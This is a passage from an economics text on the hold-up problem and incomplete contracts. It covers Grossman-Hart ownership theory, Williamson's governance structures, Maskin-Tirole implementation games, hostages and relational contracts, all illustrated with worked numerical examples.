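Hold-up is wasteful because of what people do to protect themselves from it. The $2,000 a day that moves from the owner to the publisher is a transfer, which is unfair but not wasteful in itself. Klein and colleagues expect the publisher to keep otherwise unnecessary standby presses and larger stocks, and both sides to avoid investments that would lock them in. They add that private investors face the same problem in countries whose governments do not reliably respect property. Goldberg had seen some regulation as an answer to the problem, because a regulator can protect a customer's "right to be served".

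Economists often use "hold-up problem" for one of these effects, underinvestment by people who expect to lose part of the return. A small model shows how it arises. An investor spends an amount *i* on something no court can measure, such as the care taken in adapting a machine to a partner's needs. This creates a value of 20√*i* if the two sides then trade.

The best investment for the pair maximises 20√*i* − *i*. An extra dollar adds 10/√*i* to the value, so the investor should keep spending until 10/√*i* equals 1, which happens when *i* is 100. The value is then 200 and the net gain is 100.

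Now suppose the contract does not settle how to divide the value, and the two sides bargain over it after the investor has spent the money. Neither gets anything without a deal, so they split the value equally. The investor bears the whole cost and receives half the value, or 10√*i* − *i*. An extra dollar brings the investor only 5/√*i*, which falls to 1 when *i* is 25, so the investor spends 25. The value is 100 and the net gain is 75, of which the investor keeps 25 and the partner gets 50. An investor who spent the efficient 100 would have received half of 200 and gained nothing.

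Competition before signing can compensate the investor, but it doesn't correct the underinvestment. If several possible partners want the deal, one of them may offer the investor as much as 50 to sign, which would give the investor the whole net gain of 75. But the payment doesn't depend on how much the investor then invests, so the investment is still 25, and the parties miss the additional net gain of 25 that an efficient investment would have earned.

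### What ownership changes

The equal split above assumed that neither side could do anything useful without the other. Owning the machine may change that. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as holding residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract does not settle. In its simplest example, a publisher has ordered a certain number of copies of a book and then finds that another print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

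They also describe a power station built next to a coal mine. Its boiler works badly with impure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for the contract to cover each one. If the problem turns out to be ash, a power company that owns the mine can order the miners to dig where the coal has less ash, while a mine owner that owns the power station can order changes to the boiler. If the only decision that mattered were where to dig, it would be sensible for the power company to buy just the right to make that decision. Where many decisions might matter, buying the whole mine costs less than listing them.

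In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers sign a contract that settles only who owns what. Each then makes an investment that the other can see but no court can verify. Later the important decision becomes clear, and they bargain over it at no cost. Each receives what he would have got without an agreement, plus half of the gain from agreeing. They always reach the efficient decision, whoever owns what. Ownership still affects how much each earns by investing, because it changes what he would get if the talks failed, and half of his incentive to invest comes from that payoff.

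For example, suppose the investor in the small model owns the machine and could therefore secure 60% of the value alone, which is 12√*i*. The two sides bargain over the remaining 8√*i* and split it equally, so the investor gets 16√*i*, or 80% of the value. An extra dollar of investment now brings the investor 8/√*i*, so the investor does best by investing $64.

| What the investor could secure alone | Investor's share after bargaining | Investment | Value created | Joint net gain |
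|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 60% | 80% | 64 | 160 | 96 |
| Everything | 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Buying the other firm does not always leave the pair better off, because the buyer gains control that the other firm loses, and the other firm may have investments of its own to make. Suppose the partner can also make an investment, with the same costs and returns as the first firm's. If each firm owns its own machines and could secure 30% of the value of its own investment alone, each ends up with 65% of that value and invests 42.25. Their joint net gain is 175.5. If the first firm buys the partner's machines, it can secure 60% alone, and its investment yields a net gain of 96, as before. The partner can now secure nothing alone, so it invests only 25, for a net gain of 75. The total falls to 171. The purchase would have raised the total if the partner's investment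 had been trivial.

Grossman and Hart reach the same conclusion in general terms. One firm should own both sets of assets when its investment matters much more than the other's, and the firms should stay separate when both investments matter. In their model, the owner may also invest too much. If talks broke down, a power company that owned the mine would take only the cleanest coal, however costly it was to dig. A good boiler is worth most when it burns that coal, so the company may spend more on the boiler than is best for the two businesses together.

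Grossman and Hart thought Williamson and Klein had not explained why a merger would ever do worse than a contract. If a merger reduces opportunism, a firm could buy its supplier, keep the former owner as manager, pay the old contract price and let the manager keep the profits. It would then have everything it had before, plus the power to intervene when that helped. Grossman and Hart replied that the new owner cannot promise to intervene only when it helps, because residual rights are by definition the powers nobody could specify in advance, and that the manager invests less knowing this.

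Grossman and Hart tested the idea on insurance agents in the United States, where the asset is the list of clients. An agent who serves clients well makes them more likely to renew, but the insurer cannot verify that effort, so it pays the agent commissions on renewals. If the insurer owns the list, it can raise prices or cut services and drive the clients away, depriving the agent of those commissions. An agent who owns the list can move the clients to another insurer, but the first insurer then has less reason to spend money on finding clients. Grossman and Hart therefore expected agents to own the list where renewals depend heavily on their work. Property and casualty policies are usually short, and clients judge the agent by how well he handles their claims. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, against about 12% in life insurance,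 where policies tend to last much longer.

The figures fit the theory, though the two businesses differ in other ways, and Grossman and Hart say that they interpret their model "with considerable latitude". Howard Marvel had suggested another explanation in 1982, that insurers that advertise heavily may tie agents to themselves to stop them from passing customers who came because of the advertising to a cheaper rival. Grossman and Hart answer that this does not explain why life insurance differs so much from other kinds, but they allow that a modified version could supplement their own account.

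### When does the loss occur?

Williamson and the property-rights theorists (Grossman, Hart and their followers) both start from incomplete contracts. Foss and Klein (2005) explain in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics* that they must, because if a contract settled everything, an owner would have no residual decisions to make and ownership would not matter. The two accounts differ over when the loss from hold-up occurs.

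The two pump firms stand to gain $6 million from the smaller pump. In Grossman and Hart's account, both firms know the true figures, so they agree to retool and divide the gain. The loss occurred years earlier, when the parts maker bought less suitable machines because it expected to share its returns. In Williamson's account, the machines may be exactly right, and the loss comes in year three from haggling or the fear of it.

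The two sides disagree largely because they make different assumptions about information. Grossman and Hart assume that both managers have the same information and can bargain without cost. They acknowledge that losses would also occur after the contract is signed in a more complex model with costly renegotiation. Williamson expects each firm to misstate its costs when it would gain by doing so. Benjamin Klein, whose position is between theirs, expects a quick settlement without waste where rights are clear and the two sides have similar information. He believes that General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body reached such a settlement in 1922 but a costly impasse in 1925–26.

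The printing press example can show how the two accounts differ. Suppose presses come in only one size and quality, so the owner can only choose whether to install one. He expects the publisher to force the rent down to $3,500, so he asks for a lump sum at signing to cover the $2,000 a day he would lose. On the property-rights account nothing is lost, because the publisher gets the right press and the owner recovers its cost. Williamson would still expect a loss, because every change in the newspaper's needs gives the two another chance to fight. For Williamson, then, a large appropriable quasi-rent is dangerous in itself, while for Grossman and Hart it does harm only if it changes what the investor earns from investing a little more.

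The accounts also lead to different predictions about firms. Williamson's implies that firms will have open disputes and miss improvements, even if they made all their investments long ago, and that this will happen more when conditions change often. Grossman and Hart's model contains no such disputes. It predicts that managers of an acquired firm will cut back on investments that nobody can verify, and that the buyer should be the firm whose investment matters more. Williamson's case for a merger does not depend on which firm buys the other. A finding that firms with specific assets merge more often would therefore support his account, but it would be weak evidence about Grossman and Hart's model unless it also showed whose investments mattered more.

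Each account makes an awkward assumption about the parties' rationality. Foss and Klein cite David Kreps's complaint that contract theorists assume parties cannot describe the benefits of a deal but can foresee perfectly how large they will be under each arrangement. They also cite Gregory Dow's objection, which applies to Williamson, that parties who are not rational enough to write a complete contract are assumed to be rational enough to choose the best governance structure. Williamson's assumption seems easier to accept, because a firm can learn from experience that one arrangement causes fewer disputes than another without foreseeing any particular dispute.

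In Grossman and Hart's model, the loss would disappear if the contract could settle the later decisions in advance, even if no court could measure the investments. Suppose the two sides in the small example could describe their future trade well enough to fix the partner's payment at 50 when they signed. The investor would keep everything above that, so they would invest the efficient 100 and end up with 50 instead of 25. The partner would still receive 50.

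## Why not simply write a more complete contract?

The pump firms cannot agree in advance on terms for the smaller pump, because nobody has designed the new engine yet. Maskin and Tirole argue that this need not leave firms worse off if they can forecast their payoffs. The firms could sign a contract that specifies terms in money and fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole compare this with Kenneth Arrow's account of markets, in which people first trade securities that pay out in different circumstances and buy the goods themselves later. Their result, sometimes called the irrelevance theorem, is the best argument for fuller terms, because it removes one of the main justifications for leaving gaps.

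### A game that rewards honesty

The contract has to induce people to report honestly on facts that no court can check. Maskin and Tirole build on a scheme that John Moore and Rafael Repullo published in 1988. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the scheme with an example from Hart and Moore. A seller delivers a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. Both of them know which, but a judge could not tell. They want the buyer to pay exactly what the good is worth, so they agree on this procedure:

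1. The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low".
2. If he announces "low", the seller either accepts 10 or challenges him.
3. If she challenges him, he pays a fine of 9 to an outsider, and she must offer him the good for 6.
4. If he takes the offer, she receives the 6 and also his fine.
5. If he refuses, she pays the outsider a fine of 9 herself, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

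The offer at 6 reveals whether the buyer lied. If the good is worth 14, buying it leaves him 8 and the coin toss is worth 7, so he buys. If the good is worth 10, buying it leaves him 4 and the toss is worth 5, so he refuses. The seller therefore collects 15 by challenging a lie, which is more than the 10 she would get by accepting it, but she loses money by challenging an honest report. A buyer who lies ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas honesty would have left him with zero. He therefore tells the truth, so the seller has nothing to challenge and he pays no fine.

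Honest reports can prevent underinvestment. Suppose the seller could raise the good's value from 10 to 14 by spending 3. If she and the buyer bargained later and split the value equally, she would gain only 2 from the improvement and would not make it. Under the procedure she gains 4, which exceeds her cost, so she makes the improvement.

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) extends the idea to two firms that both invest, the seller to make the product more valuable and the buyer to make it cheaper to produce. Each reports the other's figure, under threat of a similar challenge, and the price rises dollar for dollar with both the value and the cost. The seller therefore keeps all the value its investment adds, and the buyer keeps all the savings from its own. If two firms with the costs and returns of the earlier ownership example could play this game,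 each would invest the efficient 100 and their joint gain would be 200, compared with 175.5 under separate ownership, the better of the two arrangements in that example.

Maskin and Tirole would have one firm describe the product later if nobody can describe it in advance. In year three, the parts maker would list every pump it could make, with the value and cost of each. The car maker could challenge the list by producing a workable design that the parts maker had left out, and a court would have to check only whether that design was feasible. The firms could usually avoid this procedure. The parts maker would propose a single pump, and the car maker would accept it, because refusing would cost a small fee and the full procedure would not get it a better deal.

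The theorem has exceptions. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks, although nobody cares about the colour. An employer who foresees the colours can pay only for blue widgets, but one who doesn't must pay by quality, which depends partly on luck, so the worker bears a risk that paying by colour would avoid. Maskin and Tirole say, however, that virtually every model of incomplete contracts they know of meets the theorem's conditions.

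### Renegotiation

The game stops working if the players can change its rules partway through. Moore and Hart (1988) had already concluded in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that the parties' freedom to rescind a contract and negotiate a new one severely limits any built-in scheme for revising its terms.

The buyer who has lied about a good worth 14 can exploit this freedom when the seller offers him the good for 6. If he refuses, the seller owes 9 to an outsider. Neither wants the outsider to have the money, so just before she pays, they agree to keep it and split it equally. Accepting would bring the buyer 8, but refusing now brings him 7 + 4.5 = 11.5, so he refuses and a justified challenge fails. A seller who foresees this will accept 10 at the start, so the buyer gains by lying.

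Hart and Moore answered Maskin and Tirole directly in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), with a model meant to give contractual incompleteness a rigorous basis. Maskin describes the outcome of that model, and of a related one by Ilya Segal, as stark. Once the number of possible states is vast and the parties can renegotiate, they do as well with no contract at all as with games of this kind.

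Maskin and Tirole question whether rational parties need to allow renegotiation. Two firms could register their contract publicly and play the game in front of an arbitrator. They could also add a clause that lets either firm collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second deal, which would give each a reason to inform on the other. Oliver Hart pointed out to them that the firms might evade this clause by trading through a middleman.

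Their other answer is to make the fine random. A seller whose challenge fails either pays the buyer a large sum or receives the same sum from him, with equal probability. The buyer gains nothing from this on average, so he has no reason to make a justified challenge fail, while a seller who dislikes risk will avoid making an unjustified one. The draw must happen immediately after the buyer's refusal, before anyone can renegotiate, and Maskin suggests having a computer make it the instant the buyer presses a key. In theory, the scheme works for people with any aversion to risk, provided the stakes are high enough. In practice, the boards of two pump firms seem unlikely to sign such a contract.

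### Doubt and retaliation

The game also requires each side to be sure of what the other knows. Suppose that high and low quality are equally likely, and that the buyer misjudges the good about once in ten thousand times and the seller about once in a hundred. The good is worth 14 and both see this, but the buyer announces "low". A seller who expects buyers to be honest will infer that he saw a poor good and, since his judgement is much better than hers, that she is probably the one who is mistaken. With these error rates, she would put the chance that the good is worth 14 at about half of one per cent. She does not challenge, and the buyer pays 10. But a buyer who can get away with this has no reason to be honest, so the seller cannot reasonably expect honesty.

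Aghion and colleagues prove that the problem remains however small the doubts are. They also show that any game designed to produce the outcomes contract theorists usually want has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small uncertainty, though the players need not end up in it. *Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, proposes considering only a narrower class of doubts, on the ground that people typically know their own preferences better than others do. Aghion and colleagues draw a conclusion closer to Grossman and Hart's. When each side has private information, giving the seller an outside option makes the result more efficient, and owning an asset is one way to have such an option.

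*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) found that in laboratory experiments the game failed to produce honest reports in a substantial number of cases in which both players knew exactly what the good was worth. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) found that the large fines lead people to retaliate against partners who legitimately challenge them.

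In the example above, a buyer who has lied and paid his fine loses little by retaliating. If he refuses the good out of spite, he gets 7 instead of 8, but the seller is 17 worse off. She would have collected 15, and instead she pays 9 for an even chance of a good worth 14, which is an expected loss of 2.

Fehr and colleagues then designed a different procedure that accounts for people's desire to reciprocate, and it achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. Their experiments are therefore evidence against large fines more than against every contract of this type. Maskin does not suggest that anyone uses his contract, but he thinks auctions and options often use similar logic. He also accepts that people may be unable to forecast their payoffs as well as the theorem requires. Bounded rationality might then explain incomplete contracts after all, though he knew of no satisfactory model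 of it.

### Rigid terms

Lawyers make a contract more complete by adding ordinary clauses, such as a fixed price or a minimum quantity, and these often work. General Motors promised to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years before Fisher built the capacity to make them. Benjamin Klein argues that this promise took away General Motors' power to hold up Fisher.

The same promise gave Fisher power over General Motors. In *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein writes that the contract worked well for more than five years, until demand for Fisher's bodies rose far beyond what anyone had expected. Fisher then took advantage of General Motors' obligation to buy from it.

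A quantity clause could do the same to the pump firms. Suppose the car maker persuades the parts maker to invest by agreeing to buy 10,000 of the original pumps a month at $50 each, whatever happens. The car maker then redesigns its engine and has no use for those pumps, but it still owes $6 million a year for them. The parts maker could convert its machines and earn the equivalent of $42 a pump elsewhere, so releasing the car maker would cost it only $8 a pump, or $960,000 a year. It can nevertheless demand almost $6 million a year for the release, because a court will enforce the clause that was meant to protect it from hold-up.

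Klein (1996), *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, treats this danger as part of a general account of contract terms. Klein argues that firms rely on both courts and private sanctions. A private sanction is the harm a firm suffers if its partner ends the relationship or its reputation declines, and these sanctions are limited. Firms choose contract terms to make the most of them, either by controlling conduct directly or by shifting some of the potential loss from one firm to the other to suit the conditions they expect. Hold-ups occur when conditions move far enough from those expectations. By this reasoning, a quantity clause depends on a forecast of demand and can make matters worse if the forecast is wrong.

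The side that loses from a rigid term may also behave badly. In *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership and Reference Points*, Oliver Hart notes a pattern common to studies of petroleum coke, trucking, coal and aluminium contracts. When a contract comes to divide the gains unevenly, the disadvantaged party resorts to costly opportunism to escape or renegotiate it.

### Rewards for what the contract measures

Added terms can also do harm by drawing effort away from what they leave out. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect creativity. Holmström and Milgrom used the dispute over such pay to introduce *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The same problem arises when a single task has several dimensions.

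For example, suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to prepare lessons. An hour spent on test practice adds 2 points to her pupils' scores and 1 unit to what they learn. An hour spent preparing discussions adds 3 units of learning but nothing to the scores. Without a bonus, she has no preference between the two and divides her time equally, which produces 10 points and 20 units of learning. If the school adds a bonus for scores, she spends all ten hours on test practice, which produces 20 points but only 10 units of learning. This can happen even if she doesn't dislike good teaching, because the bonus only has to outweigh her reasons for dividing her time.

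A bonus does more damage the less closely its measure follows the result that matters. Education Next gives the example of a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks each spring on test preparation. Scores rise, but pupils gain few lasting skills. Prendergast (1999) adds the example of a baseball player who earns a reward for each home run and so tries to hit one when the game calls for something else. Prendergast says this happens because a contract often cannot rely on a measure of everything a worker contributes.

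This argument counts against some contract terms and in favour of others. A bonus for punctual delivery might lead the parts maker to rush its pumps, and more of them would whine. Adding a noise limit that a sound meter could check would remove that temptation, so the fuller contract would be better. The problem remains for qualities that no meter can measure, such as the care an engineer takes over a drawing. A weaker bonus is one remedy, but Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also helps to explain bureaucratic constraints and how employers divide tasks between jobs, so part of their answer lies in how a firm organises work rather than in the terms of pay.

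### Disputes over nearby gaps

A clause that settles what happens in one event can make it harder to settle what happens in another. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024) observe in *More is Less* that contracts often omit events that the parties could easily foresee and describe. They doubt that transaction costs and bounded rationality can fully explain these omissions. Their explanation is that people treat a contract as a reference point for what they deserve.

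Suppose the pump contract makes the car maker pay the whole of any large increase in the price of copper. Then the price of aluminium doubles, and the contract has no clause for that. The parts maker argues that the same rule should apply, because the two metals are alike. The car maker replies that the firms chose to protect the parts maker against copper and nothing else. Both positions are reasonable, and each firm feels cheated if it gets less than it argued for. Without the copper clause, they might have split the extra cost without a dispute.

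Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart weigh this cost against the benefit of having less to argue about when the named event occurs. In their model, parties who already agree on what a reasonable division would be are strictly better off leaving the event out. If they disagree, leaving it out can still be better, provided that the clause would have pushed their expectations further apart. The mechanism is plausible and will be familiar to anyone who has argued from a precedent. But the result is theoretical, and it does not show how often a copper clause causes more trouble over aluminium than it prevents over copper.

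### What buyers choose and what gaps cost

Peter Klein (2009), in *That Great Klein (1996) Paper*, restates Benjamin Klein's argument that contracts have gaps because parties stop adding terms when the next one would cost more than it is worth. This suggests a test, since contracts should be less complete where further terms cost more or are worth less.

More complete contracts reduce opportunism after signing and the investment distortions it causes, but they take more resources to design. Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, tested this trade-off on the United States Air Force's purchases of aircraft engines. They measured completeness by the pricing procedure in each contract, since a contract that fixes the price at the start settles more than one that leaves part of it for later. They used panel data to compare the procedures across contracts and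 over time.

The trade-off implies that the Air Force should leave more terms open when an engine is years from delivery or its technology is uncertain, because complete terms are then harder to design. It should insist on tighter terms with a supplier that has a record of disputes, because it has more reason to fear opportunism. Reynolds (1989) had already examined how time to performance, technological uncertainty and the firms' reputations influence engine contracts, in a doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised. The 1993 article concludes that the completeness the parties chose reflects a desire to minimise the economic costs of the exchange.

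That is evidence that longer contracts are not always pointless, since the Air Force and its suppliers evidently thought fuller terms were sometimes worth paying for. But it shows only what they chose, not how much a looser or tighter contract would have cost them.

Highway construction shows how much gaps in a contract can cost. Public agencies invite bids on a set of plans, and then bad weather or unexpected ground conditions force changes after the winner has started work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) used bids for paving contracts to estimate adaptation costs, which are what these changes cost beyond the work itself, including the cost of renegotiating. Their regressions suggest that bidders anticipate the gaps and adjust their bids strategically. Using a structural model, which infers unrecorded costs from a theory of how firms bid, they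 estimated adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid, or $750,000 to $1.4 million on a $10 million job. Bidders' markups from private information and market power were far smaller, although economists who study auctions have examined them much more closely.

These adaptation costs give advocates of fuller contracts a fair reason to call for better plans, but the estimate is closer to an upper limit on the savings than to a forecast. Some changes come from careless planning, which more work could prevent, and others come from conditions that nobody could have seen before digging. The estimate also leaves out the cost of that extra work.

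The agency could instead change how the contract handles surprises. Bajari and Tadelis argued in 2001 that a cost-plus contract, which pays the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, can be better than a fixed price when changes are likely and renegotiation is expensive. A contractor on a fixed price has little reason to accept a change without a new deal, while one whose costs are covered can agree to it easily. The cost-plus contract gives the contractor less reason to save money, but it leaves the parties less to dispute without describing the road in any more detail.

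### Terms about events and terms about decisions

Governance and additional terms overlap, because a contract's terms can set up governance. Maskin and Tirole's contract sets out who makes a proposal, who can object and what an objection costs, with no clause on copper or engine design. That procedure is a governance structure. An ordinary arbitration clause and the cost-plus formula are also terms. Adding more and more terms about particular events is what has limited value.

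Even those terms are often worth having. The copper clause is useful if large price changes are likely and both firms can check the price in a published index, and a noise limit is useful if a meter can settle the argument. The next clauses on the lawyers' list will cover rarer events or facts that are harder to prove, so they will prevent fewer disputes, though they may cost as much to draft and carry the same risk of becoming a weapon or an awkward precedent. No list will include the microchip that neither firm knows about. Williamson's claim therefore holds only if it is about where to spend the next dollar once the firms have written the clauses that are cheap and easy to enforce. Klein credits even the best clauses with reducing hold-up only in combination with the reputation that each firm stands to lose.

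## What can governance do that contract terms cannot?

The Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company signed a 32-year coal supply contract. They expected gaps in the detailed terms, so they added a clause to cover them. If an "inequitable condition" hurt one company, both had to "act promptly and in good faith" to correct it. The complaining company had to support its claim with data and supply any further information the other could reasonably want. If they failed to agree within sixty days, the dispute went to arbitration.

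*The Economics of Governance* (Williamson, 2005) offers this clause as an example of how practitioners can deal with gaps they cannot fill. The companies backed its promise of good faith, which resembles the general clause, with other provisions. The duty to produce data made a false claim harder to sustain, the deadline limited haggling, and an arbitrator who knew the industry could judge facts that a court might not understand. Williamson also stresses that arbitration allows more give and take than a trial, which matters when two companies have decades of business still to do.

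Arbitration is one kind of governance structure. All such structures are meant to settle questions the contract left open, before conflict destroys gains both sides could share. The two pump firms could also merge and let a manager decide those questions.

### Market, hybrid and hierarchy

Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, distinguished three general forms of governance by how they coordinate and control people and how well they adapt to change. In a market, buyers and sellers deal briefly and can easily go elsewhere. A hybrid is a long-term contract between separate firms, usually with safeguards such as arbitration. A hierarchy is a single firm in which managers give orders.

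| | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The car maker buys standard bolts from the cheapest seller | The ten-year pump contract, with an arbitrator | The car maker runs its own pump division |
| **Incentives** | Strong, because each firm keeps what it earns | Intermediate | Weak, because managers mostly earn salaries |
| **Administrative control** | Little | Some | Considerable |
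| **Adaptation** | Best when each firm can respond alone | Fairly good at both kinds | Best when several units must change together |
| **Contract law** | Legal rules, with damages from a court | The contract as a framework, with courts as a last resort | Forbearance, under which courts leave disputes to the firm |

The row on adaptation combines ideas from two writers. Friedrich Hayek admired how markets respond to a change in prices. When copper becomes scarce, thousands of firms use less of it because the price has risen, without needing to know why. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management, was interested in changes that people have to make together. If the car maker's engine plant switches to the new design in March and the pump plant switches in June, the company has no complete engines for three months. A manager can tell both plants which week to change over,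 which is hard to do through prices.

Strong incentives hinder this kind of coordination. An independent parts maker keeps every dollar it saves, so it looks hard for savings, but it also resists any change that would raise its costs for the car maker's benefit. The salaried manager of a pump division has less reason to do either. Incentives, control and contract law therefore tend to occur in particular combinations. If each of the three could be strong or weak, there would be eight combinations, but Williamson identifies the pure market with one of them and the pure hierarchy with its opposite.

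The legal scholar Ian Macneil described the ideal market transaction as "sharp in by clear agreement; sharp out by clear performance". In such a transaction, a buyer who receives the wrong bolts collects damages and finds another seller. Firms in a long relationship treat their written terms more loosely and seldom go to court, but their right to sue still matters because it limits what either side can threaten. Marc Galanter, also a legal scholar, observed in 1981 that people resolve most disputes, including those a court would hear, by avoidance, self-help and similar means. They often know enough about the problem to find a better solution than a judge applying general rules.

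Courts will hear a dispute between two companies over price, delay or quality, but Williamson points out that they refuse to hear the same dispute between two divisions of one firm unless somebody shows fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The pump division cannot sue the engine division for paying too little for its pumps, so head office settles the dispute. This refusal, which Williamson calls forbearance, makes a manager's order final in a way that is hard to reproduce in a contract between firms. Forbearance covers only the firm's internal affairs, so neighbours whose water the pump plant pollutes can still take the firm to court.

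### Matching transactions to structures

Williamson's central prediction, the alignment hypothesis, is that people match transactions to governance structures in a way that mainly keeps transaction costs down. The match depends on how specific the assets are to the transaction, how much uncertainty there is, and how often the parties trade.

Specificity matters most, and Williamson compares the three structures by drawing their transaction costs as curves that rise with it. In an invented example, let *k* measure specificity, starting at zero for assets that anyone could use, and let the cost be 1 + 4*k* in a market, 3 + 2*k* in a hybrid and 7 + *k* in a firm. The market is cheapest when *k* is below 1, the hybrid between 1 and 4, and the firm above 4. The firm has the highest starting cost because it has to pay for its bureaucracy, but its cost rises most slowly because a manager can order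 a change that separate firms would have to negotiate.

Uncertainty matters because specific assets lead to hold-up only when conditions change. The more often conditions change, the more often firms that depend on each other have to reach a new agreement.

The prediction about frequency is weaker because frequent trade has two opposing effects. An arbitration panel or a pump division costs money to set up, and that cost is easier to justify if the firms will use it every week. But firms that trade every week also have more chances to build a reputation, which reduces the need for either. Williamson says the net effect depends on the particulars.

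The transaction cost hypothesis competes with the idea that technology determines what a firm owns. The standard example was a company that makes both iron and steel, which saves fuel because the iron is still hot when it reaches the steel furnace. Williamson answers that this saving requires only that the two plants be next to each other, and they could have different owners. He explains common ownership by the fact that neither plant can move, so under separate ownership each would be exposed to hold-up by the other.

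Williamson also applies the theory to Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. Boeing outsourced the highly specialised fuselage to Vought Aircraft Industries, although the work needed large specific investments and was likely to need repeated changes. After costly delays, Boeing brought the work in-house. Williamson argues that applying his theory would have prevented this mistake. He admits that it does not yet cover another of Boeing's problems, coordinating many related suppliers at once. One famous failure, chosen after the outcome was known, is also much weaker evidence than a statistical test across many firms.

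### The price of an unprotected deal

Governance costs money, so a firm must decide whether the protection is worth the cost. Suppose a component costs $100 to make on special-purpose machines, and there is a 20% chance that the buyer will exploit the supplier's dependence, costing the supplier $50 per unit. The expected loss is $10 per unit, so the supplier needs a price of at least $110 to break even.

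The two firms could add an arbitration procedure and a penalty for early cancellation, which together cost $4 per unit and reduce the chance of the loss to 2%. The expected loss falls to $1, and the break-even price becomes $100 + $4 + $1 = $105. The safeguard is worth buying only if it costs less than the $9 it cuts from the expected loss.

If suppliers compete for the contract, a buyer who protects them against hold-up gets a lower price. Williamson concludes that a sensible buyer will therefore offer protection without suppliers having to plead for it. The buyer doesn't have this reason to offer protection when the supplier uses general-purpose machines and could sell to anyone.

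The buyer also has two options that avoid the risk of hold-up. General-purpose machines might make the component for $107, or the buyer could make it in-house on the special machines for $106, including $6 of bureaucratic costs. The best choice changes if conditions become more turbulent. Suppose the chance of the loss rises to 60% without the safeguard and 10% with it.

| Arrangement | Cost in calm conditions | Cost in turbulent conditions |
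|---|---|---|
| General-purpose machines, bought in the market | $107 | $107 |
| Special machines, no safeguard | $110 | $130 |
| Special machines, with the safeguard | **$105** | $109 |
| Special machines, made in-house | $106 | **$106** |

In calm conditions, the buyer will use the cheaper special machines if it has the safeguard. Without the safeguard, making the component in-house would be cheapest, and a buyer that couldn't do that would use general-purpose machines at $107. In turbulent conditions, too much risk remains even with the safeguard, so the buyer does better to make the component itself. Williamson calls the firm the form of "last resort", to be tried only after markets and hybrids have failed.

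The same reasoning applies to employment. A firm cannot buy its workers, so it has to protect their firm-specific skills by contract. Williamson expects workers who have learned skills that only one employer values to ask for higher pay if that employer can dismiss them freely. Severance pay and a grievance procedure reduce the extra pay they ask for, and pension rights that workers lose if they leave early protect the employer's spending on training. Workers whose skills are just as useful to other employers, such as an accountant who could work anywhere, do not need these protections.

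A bank that finances an ordinary lorry can seize and sell it if the borrower defaults, but it would get little for dies that are useful for only one pump. Williamson therefore expects firms to finance general-purpose assets with debt and specific assets with shares. Shareholders have no fixed repayment to enforce, so they need other protection. He sees the board of directors as a safeguard for them, because it can examine the accounts, review large investments and replace the managers.

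### Hostages

A promise is more convincing if the person who made it would lose something by breaking it. Economists call such a promise a credible commitment. Williamson (2005), in *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?*, lists penalties for breach, extra disclosure and specialised dispute procedures as ways to support a contract between firms. In a 1983 article, he compared some commitments to the old practice of rulers handing over somebody they valued as a hostage to guarantee a treaty.

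A bond can do the same for the pump firms. Suppose the parts maker's machines are worth $10 million if the car maker keeps buying its pumps and $4 million if it stops. Without a bond, the car maker would switch to another kind of pump to save $2 million, even though the parts maker would lose $6 million and the two firms together would be $4 million worse off. If the car maker had posted a $6 million bond, payable to the parts maker on cancellation, it would not give up $6 million to save $2 million. It would still switch to save $9 million, because it would keep $3 million after forfeiting the bond. The bond would cover the parts maker's loss.

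The contract doesn't have to list the reasons for which the car maker may cancel, because the bond makes the car maker take the parts maker's loss into account whatever the reason, including one that neither firm foresaw. But the bond has to match that loss. If it were $8 million, the parts maker would gain $2 million from a cancellation and might try to provoke one by being difficult about deliveries.

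Firms can avoid this temptation by choosing a hostage that is valuable to the giver but useless to the holder. The car maker might build a test centre beside the parts maker's pump plant and would have to abandon the centre if it left. The parts maker would gain nothing from the empty building, so it would have no reason to drive the car maker away, but it would also get no compensation if the car maker left.

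People sometimes use unusual commitments when they cannot arrange better ones. Williamson mentions Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750 BC on which the parties to treaties called curses on themselves if they broke their promises. One ruler promised military help and added, "as wasted seeds do not sprout, may my seed never rise". This was a good hostage if the ruler believed in curses, because his ally gained nothing by triggering the curse.

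### When the future outweighs the gain from cheating

Many firms manage without a bond. Stewart Macaulay, an American law professor, interviewed business people in Wisconsin and reported in 1963 that they often planned their deals loosely and rarely used the law to settle disputes. Macneil developed the idea that a long-term deal is a relationship with its own norms, and that the written document is only one part of it. Economists use the term relational contract more narrowly, for an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings, not because a court would enforce it.

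Williamson expects firms to abandon the spirit of a deal and insist on its letter when doing so would gain them more than the discounted value of continuing the relationship.

Suppose the parts maker earns a surplus of 10 in each period from dealing with the car maker, compared with its next-best option. Its discount factor is 0.9, which means that it values a dollar next period at 90 cents today. If it cheats now and the car maker never deals with it again, it loses

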